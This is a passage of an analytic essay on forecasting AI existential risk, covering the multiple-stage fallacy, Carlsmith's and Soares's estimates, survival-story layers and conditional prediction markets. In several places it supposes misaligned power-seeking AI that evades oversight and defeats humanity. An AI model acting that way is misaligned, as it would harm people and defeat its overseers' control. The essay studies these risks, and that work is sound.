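Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way such estimates can come out too low. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons for this. People don't update far enough after each stage, which is the mistake that turns 34% into 25%. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

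Nate Soares of MIRI accuses Carlsmith of the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares notes that if people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50%, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce about 1.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's example is Nate Silver's forecast, which divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. If Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, early success should have greatly raised the probability of later success.

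The two-failure example supports part of this. Suppose developers make six attempts instead of two, and each fails with probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%, but the probability that all six fail is 13%. Soares also holds that the probabilities at later stages should become so extreme that adding stages would hardly lower the total, but whether they do depends on what the stages have in common. In this example, the probability that the next attempt fails rises with each failure, from 50% to 68%, then 76%, then 79%. It never exceeds 80%, because each attempt has a 20% chance of success even if alignment is hard. A long list of stages can therefore have a low total without any fallacy.

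Soares's own estimate uses a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix. Its premises are that APS systems become feasible by 2070, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
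| Misaligned ones cause a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Total | 5% | 77% |

Soares gets about 69% with six premises. He takes the drop from 77% as a sign that even he underestimates the later probabilities. Carlsmith's total is about the same with three premises as with six. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises isn't what makes the total low, because Carlsmith had already become used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the numbers consistent.

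A better check is how much of the gap the fallacy could explain. If Carlsmith had treated premises 4 to 6 as certain once the first three were true, his total would have been only 21%. If he had treated all of the last five as certain, it would have been 65%, the probability he gave the first. So neglected links between later stages can't raise his estimate from 5% to 77%. Soares also expects powerful AI sooner and thinks it much harder to align, and the two would still disagree about this if they both handled every conditional probability perfectly.

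Their disagreement about the later stages is partly about what a disaster would cause. Soares thinks AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would rarely stop short of killing everyone, and that society would waste any warning it got, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith cites the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he was sympathetic to Soares's first point and had been considering a higher number for premise 5. Doubling that number to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

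In the report, Carlsmith had already warned that people may find it hard to imagine updating on earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He also pointed out that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. In his replies to Soares, he adds that some claims do have many independent parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks a good argument states any shared cause as a separate premise. For the Trump forecast, that would mean first estimating the probability that Trump was an effective campaigner.

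One of Carlsmith's replies helps separate the two readings. He says that how easy alignment is, when powerful AI arrives and how well society responds seem mostly unrelated in the world itself. He thinks the best candidates for a link between them are "more epistemically-flavored", such as the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. If AI arrived early, as Yudkowsky's followers expected, a forecaster might start to trust Yudkowsky's other predictions, including that alignment is hard, even if the early arrival had not made alignment any harder.

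Suppose a forecaster is 25% confident that a pessimistic outlook is right. Three premises each have a probability of 90% if it is right and 30% if it is wrong, and are otherwise independent. Each premise then has an overall probability of 45%, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 9%. But learning that one premise is true should raise the forecaster's probability for another to 60%, and learning that two are true should raise the probability of the third to 75%. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.75, or about 20%. No premise causally affects another, so a forecaster who adjusted only for causal connections would underestimate the risk by more than half.

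An average like this one can also hide a large difference between possible worlds. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Someone can make a statement of that kind and still have a much higher credence in disaster than the stated figure. In the two-failure example, the risk that both attempts fail is 64% if alignment is hard and 4% if it is easy. Someone who is 60% confident that it is easy can say that the risk is probably 4%, but should still be 28% confident that both attempts will fail.

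Soares's other criticism is that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on a list of conditions, when it may be survival that depends on such a list. For example, he says that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would leave a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that this assumes all three are necessary, and that humanity might well survive without one of them. Either list gives too low a probability for its outcome if that outcome can happen in other ways. The people consulted for *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* agreed on the need to balance the two framings.

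A more recent estimate shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecaster has updated enough. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog described five ways humanity might escape. Developers might never build superintelligent agents (10%), ordinary training might align them (70%), better methods might align them if ordinary training fails (70%), people might shut AI down after a near miss (60%), or AI might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. When accused of the fallacy, the blogger replied that each number is conditional on the failure of the earlier escapes. Harms answers that describing the numbers as conditional doesn't guarantee that the blogger actually conditioned them on those failures.

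The two numbers for alignment show what might go wrong. Suppose the blogger is 25% confident that alignment is hard, and both ordinary training and better methods fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Ordinary training then fails 30% of the time, as in the estimate. But once it has failed, alignment is 75% likely to be hard, and better methods fail 70% of the time instead of 30%, which would make the total 6%. The blogger may have reasons to expect better methods to succeed where ordinary training had failed, and the original figure may already account for that failure. One way to check is to ask forecasters how likely better methods are to work, both before and after supposing that ordinary training has failed. If their two answers are the same, they should be able to explain why the failure doesn't change their estimate.

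### If powerful AI arrives later

Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI arrives after 2070. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds. But "if AGI arrives after 2070" can mean either that we learn AGI was slow to arrive or that someone deliberately delays it. Only the odds given a deliberate delay show what a pause would achieve.

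Suppose AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and there are two equally likely hypotheses about what it takes. It may require a deep understanding of intelligence, in which case it has a 90% probability of arriving after 2070. Or it may only require larger versions of existing systems, in which case that probability is 10%. The risk of catastrophe depends on both the hypothesis and the date:

| What AGI requires | Risk if it arrives by 2070 | Risk if it arrives later |
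|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | 20% | 10% |
| Larger systems | 60% | 40% |

If we learn that AGI arrived after 2070, we should be 90% confident that it required deep understanding, and the risk is (0.9 × 0.10) + (0.1 × 0.40), or 13%. If we learn that it arrived by 2070, the risk is 56%. Each arrival period is equally likely, so the risk without a delay is the average of the two, 34.5%. If governments delay AGI until after 2070 whatever it requires, the risk is (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.40), or 25%. The delay would therefore reduce the risk by 9.5 points. This is a large benefit, but it is less than a quarter of the 43-point difference between 56% and 13%, so that difference should not be read as the effect of a delay.

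These figures assume that a deliberate delay is as useful as a natural one, which it may not be. Researchers might use a pause to work on alignment, or they might lose access to the systems they need to study. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how quickly alignment work would reduce the risk and the other existential risks humanity faces in the meantime. It also considers war and "hardware overhang", a surplus of computing power that could speed up progress once development resumes. Someone who learns only that AGI arrived late doesn't know which of these conditions a pause would create.

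A deadline can also make a delay look better than it is. Carlsmith's estimate covers catastrophes by 2070, so a pause that postponed APS systems to 2071 would reduce it to zero, even if the same catastrophe still happened later. Carlsmith notes that the estimate would be higher with a later deadline, or if we assumed that sufficiently advanced systems had arrived. If we treat premise 1 (that such systems will be feasible by 2070) as certain and keep the other five probabilities unchanged, his original total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. But 7.9% is the figure for someone who learns only that premise 1 is true. Anyone who learns that the systems became feasible decades earlier should reconsider the other five probabilities as well.

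### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, as well as extinction. Their model has four layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
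- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets a 66% probability of doom, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will hold will put doom above 5% unless they are at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed.

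Like Carlsmith's, this estimate multiplies the probabilities of a series of events that must all happen for humanity to lose, so it is open to the same charge of neglecting links between them. Cappelen and colleagues state the chain rule correctly, but their illustration obscures how the layers may be linked. They compare the layers to four coins, each with its own bias, and humanity tosses the next coin only if the last one landed tails. If we know the biases, a tail gives us no information about the next coin, so it makes no difference whether we learn of the tail or cause it. But nobody knows the biases of the four layers. If the coins came from a mint that might be making them all land tails too often, each tail we observed would give us more reason to expect another.

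Cappelen and colleagues say that the layers face structurally independent challenges, but also that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Conflict between AI systems and people would threaten both layers, as would safety methods that depend on fallible people or devices. So if alignment has failed, oversight probably faces worse conditions than otherwise expected. If the two layers are linked as strongly as the system and its correction in the two-failure example, oversight fails 68% of the time after alignment has failed, and the 6.25% estimate rises to 8.5%.

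Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes a more direct link. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose we give oversight a 50% chance of working overall, and half of that chance comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, and oversight has only a 25% chance of working. The probability of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the original estimate. Grossi gets 10.4% by also including oversight methods that depend on a successful ban.

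This link works on both readings. If a saboteur made the most powerful AI systems misaligned, any oversight that relied on them would fail, although the sabotage would not be evidence about whether alignment was hard. The exact numbers are less reliable. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would certainly provide oversight, so this kind of oversight should be at least as probable as alignment, which is 50%, but the calculation gives it only 25%. The original 50% for oversight was also already meant to be conditional on alignment failing. Grossi's argument is a good reason to doubt that someone who knows nothing else should choose 50% for that conditional probability. It does not show that the formula is wrong, and Grossi accepts it.

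The list of layers may also be incomplete. Grossi notes that adding a layer for unknown ways of surviving, with a 50% chance of success, would halve the 6.25%. If that layer turned out to be four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, the total would fall to 0.39%. As with Soares's six steps, the answer depends heavily on how finely we divide the possibilities. Dung, another philosopher who replied to the paper, gives an example of a possibility that forecasters might miss, which is that many powerful, misaligned AI systems keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a special case of oversight, but Dung warns that a forecaster who didn't think of it would still underestimate the chance that oversight succeeds.

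Dung concludes that the survival-story method gives an upper bound on the risk and that arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, so forecasters should use both. Comparing them is a useful check, because at least one estimate must be wrong if the lower bound is above the upper bound. However, the upper bound is too high if the list leaves out ways to survive, and it may be too low to be an upper bound at all if the forecaster ignores links between failures, as the 25% was in the two-failure example.

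Vredenburgh identifies another way the model could understate the risk. The model treats humanity as safe once one layer succeeds, which makes sense if the danger is a single decisive event. But the danger might build gradually as institutions come to depend on many connected AI systems, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. In that case, a technical plateau would not end the danger, because the systems already in use could keep weakening those institutions.

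Like any overall forecast, these totals include guesses about what people will choose. For example, the blogger's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence allows for a global ban. Harms objects to treating that possibility as a reason for calm, since a ban is one of the things people are trying to decide on. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a safety strategy may be more relevant to a decision-maker. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. The planner should compare that limit with the risk if they allowed the technology, not with an overall forecast.

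Grossi's discussion of bans shows how much the strategy can matter. "The ban fails" may mean that nobody tried to impose one, or that governments tried and a powerful AI emerged anyway. In Grossi's scenario, research loses its funding after an attempted ban, so people have only outdated methods for controlling the AI that eventually appears. The AI might also conclude from the attempt that humanity is a threat to it.

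Suppose powerful AI is technically possible, alignment fails half the time, and oversight then fails half the time if nobody has tried a ban. The risk without an attempt is 25%. If a failed attempt raises the probability that oversight fails to 70%, the risk after a failed ban is 35%. An attempt with a 40% chance of success would reduce the overall risk to 0.6 × 0.35, or 21%, but one with a 20% chance of success would raise it to 28%. Observers who only hear that governments have tried a ban need a different estimate. Governments are more likely to try one after a serious accident, so the news could raise the observers' estimate even if the attempt itself had lowered the risk.

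## Can conditional betting markets tell a decision-maker what to do?

A government that wants to know what a ban would achieve could ask experts or let people bet. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the traders as a group treat the event as about 30% likely, since anyone who thought it much more likely could expect to profit by buying. A conditional market works the same way, but refunds the bet unless a specified condition is met. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election, on the condition that a certain candidate drops out, and a second contract for the case in which the candidate stays. The post calls the two prices "exactly what a decision maker needs".

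The refund determines which reading the prices follow. Suppose a trader pays p dollars for a contract on B that is conditional on A.

- If A and B both happen, the trader gains 1 − p.
- If A happens without B, the trader loses p.
- If A doesn't happen, the trader gets the money back.

The expected profit is P(A and B) × (1 − p) − P(A and not B) × p, which simplifies to P(A and B) − p × P(A). This is zero when p = P(A and B) / P(A), the ratio that defines P(B|A). The market therefore rewards traders for accurately estimating the conditional probability on its epistemic reading.

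In the slides for *Conditional Markets*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, builds the same bet out of tickets. A trader pays $1 for four tickets, one for each combination of war or no war and US troops moving or not moving. Exactly one will pay $1. The rate at which traders swap "war and troops move" tickets for "troops move" tickets is the probability of war given that the troops move.

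In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 600 deploy and 69 of those cause a catastrophe, so the fair price for catastrophe given deployment is 11.5 cents. The risk if a government ordered everyone to deploy was 21%. A trader who paid 21 cents for one contract on each developer would get 400 refunds, spend $126 on the other 600 contracts and collect $69. (This assumes that the exchange survives to pay the winners, which rules out bets on human extinction.)

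Marginal Revolution's election example comes from Maine, where a scandal in July 2026 raised the market probability that the Democratic candidate would drop out from 9% to 96%. The probability of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing that 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability of dropping out, suggests that the party's chances are about 10 points better without the candidate. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the scandal didn't affect the race in other ways, and conditional contracts would give a cleaner estimate. But even perfect conditional prices might mislead the party. If the candidate is more likely to leave when a strong replacement is ready, that will raise the price of "wins if the candidate drops out". Forcing the candidate out with no replacement ready would then help the party less than the prices suggest.

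### Futarchy and decision selection bias

Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government based on conditional markets. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the newsletter of the prediction-market site Manifold, explains that voters and their representatives would decide what to aim for and how to measure it. Anyone could then bet on how well each policy would do by that measure, and the government would adopt the policy with the best forecast, judging by the market prices. If he had the money, Hanson would also run markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter, according to notes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

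Hanson has long recognised that conditional prices can differ from the effects of a decision, a problem he calls decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates it with a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Here is a simplified version with two equally likely possibilities.

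| State of the company | Share price if the board dismisses the chief | Share price if it keeps the chief | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | $80 | $50 | Dismisses |
| Thriving | $110 | $120 | Keeps |

On average, the shares would be worth $95 if the board dismissed the chief and $85 if the chief stayed, so someone who knew only what the traders know should favour dismissal. But the traders expect the board to dismiss the chief only if the company is in trouble, so they will pay $80 for a share conditional on dismissal and $120 for one conditional on the chief staying. The prices suggest that keeping the chief adds $40 to the value of a share, when on average it subtracts $10. The state of the company is a hidden common cause of the decision and the share price.

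The board in this example doesn't need the market, because it already knows the answer. But the prices can mislead others who rely on them, such as a shareholder who wants to know whether the chief is any good, or a board that knows part of the answer and hopes to learn the rest. Hanson says he designed his own example as a worst case, and he uses diagrams with other correlations between the two share values to argue that the problem is rare. However, the size of the bias also depends on how often real boards know more than the traders do, which the diagrams can't show.

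Prices can also mislead when the decision makes no difference. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum essay, gives an election example in which the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever of two candidates someone installs as president. But the probability given that one candidate wins differs from the probability given that the other wins. A voter who compared conditional prices would wrongly see a reason to prefer one candidate.

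### The market with two coins

Hanson's usual answer is to base the decision on the prices alone, so that no board with private knowledge is involved. The blogger Dynomight argued that this doesn't solve the problem, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Traders in the other coin get their money back.

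Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But before the market closes, other traders may discover whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, someone will flip it, and contract holders will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get a refund. A trader can therefore pay far more than 59 cents for a coin B contract and still profit.

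A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned this into a real market. The rules, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, added that everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Traders used Manifold's currency, which *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* explains is play money. The price of coin B soon rose to 90%. Another user set up derivative markets on both coins to try to correct it, but the gap remained.

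The 90% is close to what the incentives predict. Hanson allows for a small probability, α, that the markets end up choosing the wrong coin after the truth is out. A contract on coin B then counts in two cases: the coin always lands heads and someone flips it, or it always lands tails and someone flips it by mistake. The fair price is the share of these cases that pay:

0.59 × (1 − α) / [0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α]

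A price of 90 cents corresponds to an α of about 14%. If α were 50%, meaning the choice was unrelated to the truth about coin B, the price would be 59 cents. The observed price could also have had other causes, since people have less reason to be careful with play money.

Dynomight concluded that the experiment confirmed the prediction, because everyone knew coin A was more likely to land heads yet bid coin B far above it. Dynomight also noted that the prices reflected causes by the time the market closed. Bailey's rules work well for a decision made at the close, because they lead to coin B when it always lands heads and to coin A otherwise. The probability of heads is then 0.59 + (0.41 × 0.60), or about 84%. It would be a mistake to read the early price of 90 cents as advice on which coin to flip that day.

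Dynomight then proposed different rules, under which the bias can last until the decision. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is equally likely to end before or after the truth comes out. If traders expect coin B to have the higher price until the truth comes out, its contracts count in 79.5% of cases and pay in 59%, so they are worth about 74 cents. That is more than the 60 cents for coin A, so the expectation is correct. If a 1 then comes up first, someone flips the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But under these rules coin B would have the higher price as long as it had more than about a 43% chance of always landing heads, so the reduction could be as large as 17 points.

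Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased under both sets of rules. He blames the bias on making the decision depend on information that may emerge after traders set the price. His advice is "Don't do that." If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a separate market just before each possible moment, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. This solves the problem in the example. The contracts for flipping a coin immediately would trade at 60 and 59 cents, and waiting would be priced higher if the truth was likely to come out soon.

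The Manifold newsletter takes Hanson's side and compares the problem in the coin example to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for republics but not a reason to abandon them. It says that the example needs three unusual features: exact odds, information that comes out before the market closes, and a decision that follows automatically from the prices. The early information is essential, but the exact odds are not, since the bias appears for a wide range of odds. It is also odd to call the automatic decision unusual, since futarchy proposes making decisions that way.

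The newsletter also reports an experiment more favorable to conditional markets, in which a user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the rest of Manifold. Tumbles locked in each move, then opened markets on the three possible replies. Manifold played the reply with the highest price at a fixed time and won 4–3. The writer doubts that this was a meaningful test. A player choosing at random would win half of such matches.

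### When the prices make the decision

According to Overcoming Bias, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain. This is an argument for letting the prices decide. If the decision-maker follows the prices at a known moment, and those prices already contain everything the traders know, the traders learn nothing more from the decision. Hanson would measure prices over a short, announced period and pay extra for information just before it, to bring out anything traders were holding back.

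Picking the option with the higher price assumes that traders have a reason to make both prices accurate, which they may not. Suppose option A would succeed with probability 80% and option B with probability 70%. One trader knows this, but the prices are 75 cents for A and 20 cents for B. The exchange uses a standard rule, under which moving a price from q to the true probability p earns an expected profit proportional to (p − q)². If the trader corrects both prices, the decision-maker picks A, the trades on B are void, and the expected profit is proportional to 0.05² = 0.0025. If the trader instead pushes A down to 60 cents and raises B to 70, the decision-maker picks B, the trades on A are void, and the expected profit is proportional to 0.5² = 0.25, which is 100 times as much. This manipulation works only if no other informed trader bids A back up before the market closes.

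*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) states the general result that no scoring rule can always make honesty the best policy if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces this to a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm. It also reports a later result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that a decision-maker can still learn from honest reports how good the recommended option is. The decision-maker can't count on honest estimates for the other options.

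*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a forum essay, argues that selection bias also remains when market prices determine the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may believe that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong, in which case buying "approved" contracts is a bet on a strong economy.

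Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and national welfare would be 100 in good times and 50 in bad. The statue would lower it by 5 in either case. If the market approves the statue with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad, then:

- Expected welfare given approval: (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 45) = 85
- Expected welfare given rejection: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 50) = 60

The prices favour the statue by 25 points, although building it would cost 5. Traders can produce these prices without being foolish, because someone who bet only on the statue's effects would lose money. The essay adds that, conversely, the market might reject a useful bailout because approving one would signal a coming crisis.

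The weak point of the essay's model is that it assumes approval is more common in good times (the 0.8 and 0.2) instead of deriving this from how people trade. If the prices were 85 and 60 whatever the state of the economy, the rule would approve the statue every time. Approval would then no longer be a sign of good times, and "approved" contracts would be worth 70, the average with the statue. "Rejected" contracts would always be refunded, so they could trade at almost any price, and small traders would gain nothing by correcting it. A trader with enough money could buy them until their price passed 70. The market would then reject the statue, and the "rejected" contracts would be worth 75, the average without it. So a false belief about what approval means can sustain itself, but only while no trader has both the money and the confidence to bet against it.

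The essay concedes that the bias shrinks when traders are well informed, and argues that it is worst when knowledge is scattered, which is when a market would be most useful. Its only real-world evidence comes from an internal market at Ford in the mid-2000s, where employees bet on whether customers would like a proposed feature if Ford tested it. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low and middling prices did much worse than the prices implied. The essay suggests that employees took the decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit. That is possible, but Ford later said that it had never shown some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled those markets instead of letting them expire at zero. Ford's managers also chose which features to test, so the case is weak evidence about markets whose prices determine the decision.

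### Letting decision-makers trade

If a board insists on deciding for itself, Hanson would let its members bet or have them tell traders what they know. Betting is less effective. Suppose the company in the table is in trouble, so the board will dismiss the chief. A director who knows this can see that a share conditional on the chief staying should be priced at $50, not $120. But the director can't profit by betting against the $120 price, because the exchange will refund those bets after the dismissal. The $80 price conditional on dismissal is already right, so the director has no profitable conditional bet to make, and the misleading prices remain.

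The director could profit by selling the company's ordinary shares, which would trade at about $100, the average of $80 and $120. Other traders might take the sale as bad news and reconsider the conditional prices. A public statement from the board would correct them more reliably. Once traders knew that the company was in trouble, they would correctly price the shares at $80 with a dismissal and $50 without one.

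### Deciding at random

When a lottery makes the decision, the decision isn't evidence of anything, so conditional prices match the decision's effects. Hanson imagined a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, if both show a one (a 1-in-36 chance), flips a coin to decide. Traders would bet on what happens in those cases. For the 1,000 developers, a contract on catastrophe given deployment by lottery would have a fair price of 21 cents.

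The bets must apply only to the random cases. The essay on futarchy considers a version in which a coin decides 5% of the time and the bets cover every decision. In the statue example, this would lower the probability of approval in good times from 80% to 78.5%, and the statue's apparent advantage only from 25 points to 23.5.

Hanson more recently proposed rejecting at random 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted, since this does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be limited to the random rejections. The statue example suggests that they would. Out of 1,000 similar proposals, half made in good times and half in bad, the market approves 400 in good times and 100 in bad. Random rejection then removes 20 of the 400 and 5 of the 100.

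| What happens to the proposal | In good times | In bad times | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market approves it and it goes ahead | 380 | 95 | 85 |
| The market approves it but the lottery rejects it | 20 | 5 | 90 |
| The market or the lottery rejects it | 120 | 405 | About 61 |

Comparing the first two rows correctly shows that going ahead causes a 5-point loss. Comparing the first row with the last still makes the statue look excellent, because ordinary rejections far outnumber the random ones.

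Academic work on decision markets proposes a similar remedy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2014 that forecasters have reason to be honest if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. A forecast about an option with a 1% chance then counts 100 times as much if that option is chosen. This division works like the one in Pearl's formula for do(A). According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

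To keep forecasters honest this way, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making such choices very unlikely leads to erratic payments and large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. It tries to avoid random choices by using other forecasters as a stand-in for the result nobody can observe. Such a method would depend on how much those forecasters know.

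When a decision could end in catastrophe, even a 1% chance of acting against the forecast may be too much. Hanson's one-sided lottery is more acceptable because a government could randomly refuse a few of the AI systems it was about to permit, but would never have to release one it thought dangerous.

The futarchy essay raises a further objection to bets that count only when the decision is random. Suppose a coin awards a public contract in 1% of cases, and officials decide the rest, usually by following the prices. A bad contractor could bid up the price of its own success. It would win the contract about 79% of the time and lose its bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to stake nearly 160 times what the contract is worth. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, since their money would be tied up for a return they would almost never receive. The essay also makes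 a weaker objection, that traders would price in the officials' use of the market and so return to the epistemic reading. This doesn't follow, because the exchange refunds every bet in the cases where officials decide.

### Insuring traders against refunds

Defenders of random markets propose two ways to deal with idle money. If bets count only once in 1,000 times, whoever runs the market can multiply the stakes by 1,000, which leaves the expected cost the same, and buy insurance against the rare large payment. Alternatively, they can open markets on 1,000 questions and announce that a lottery will pick one to be decided by a coin flip, with all bets on the other 999 void. A trader can then use the same money on all 1,000 questions, because only one set of bets will count.

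Either arrangement would make honest trading more worthwhile, and larger stakes would also make manipulation more expensive. But under both, the decision-maker must still actually decide at random once in 1,000 times, and traders must believe that this will happen. Insurance wouldn't work in an ordinary conditional market, because to compensate a trader for a refund on coin A, the insurer would have to know how coin A would have landed if someone had flipped it.

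### Which reading does a decision need?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a decision-maker needs the counterfactual probability, which some philosophers dispute. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the choice between counterfactual and epistemic probabilities as a choice between two kinds of expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

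- Evidential: the sum of P(outcome|act) × value of the outcome
- Causal: the sum of P(the outcome would follow if one did the act) × value of the outcome

Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act with the highest total by the first formula, which is the act they would be most pleased to learn they had done. Causal decision theory, which Gibbard and Harper defended, uses the second formula.

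The standard example is based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Fisher was wrong, but suppose he were right and smoking itself were harmless. Out of 1,000 people, 200 have the gene. Half of them get cancer whether or not they smoke, and 160 of them smoke. Of the other 800 people, 160 smoke and none get cancer. So 80 of the 320 smokers get cancer, or 25%, compared with 20 of the 680 non-smokers, or about 3%. If someone forced a random person to smoke or not to smoke, that person's probability of cancer would be 10% either way.

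Suppose a person enjoys smoking and thinks cancer would be 100 times as bad as smoking is pleasant. Smoking scores 1 − 25 = −24 under the evidential formula and abstaining scores about −3, so the person should abstain. Under the causal formula, smoking scores 1 − 10 = −9 and abstaining scores −10, so the person should smoke. Most people prefer the causal answer here, because abstaining would give up a pleasure without preventing any cancer.

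Defenders of evidential decision theory, notably Ellery Eells, reply that it gives the same answer once we consider what the person knows. A gene would presumably make people smoke by giving them a desire to, which philosophers call a "tickle". Suppose that 160 people with the gene and 160 without it feel the tickle, and that the gene has no further influence on who smokes. Someone who notices the tickle should put their probability of cancer at 80/320, or 25%, before deciding whether to smoke. Their choice gives them no further evidence about their genes, so the probability stays at 25% either way and both theories recommend smoking.

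The reply depends on self-knowledge, but people don't always know why they want something, and a gene might affect a choice without producing any feeling. When the reply works, it is because the person can already see the common cause.

The theories are harder to reconcile in Newcomb's problem. A person can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The expected winnings are $990,000 given that the person takes only the closed box, and $11,000 given that they take both. Yet taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the predictor did. Noticing a tickle may not help, because the predictor may have foreseen the person's whole train of thought.

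Price (2011) treats such problems as a conflict between a principle sensitive to causes and one sensitive only to evidence, and finds a similar conflict when chance replaces causation. Some philosophers deny that the conflict arises for the person choosing. According to Schwarz in *A dutch book against CDT?*, they hold that people who are deliberating should not treat their own acts as evidence about the past.

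In 2017 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem to argue that futarchy follows evidential decision theory. Traders would price the winnings at $990,000 if the decision-maker takes one box and $11,000 if they take both, so a decision-maker who followed the prices would take one box. This holds even if every trader accepts causal decision theory, because bets on the option not chosen are refunded and traders therefore profit from getting the conditional probabilities right. The futarchy essay accepts this point but argues that public policy needs causal estimates regardless of what one thinks about Newcomb's problem.

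Evidential decision theorists can agree with much of that, because the prices depend on the traders' evidence and a decision-maker usually has different evidence. The tickle reply applies to people who know their own reasons, and traders betting on someone else's decision mostly don't know the reasons for it. In the developer example, traders will pay 11.5 cents for a bet on catastrophe given deployment. But under either theory, a developer who knows that alignment is hard should put the risk at 40%, and a government that orders deployment without consulting engineers should put it at 21%.

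## What do expert surveys and public risk figures assume people will do?
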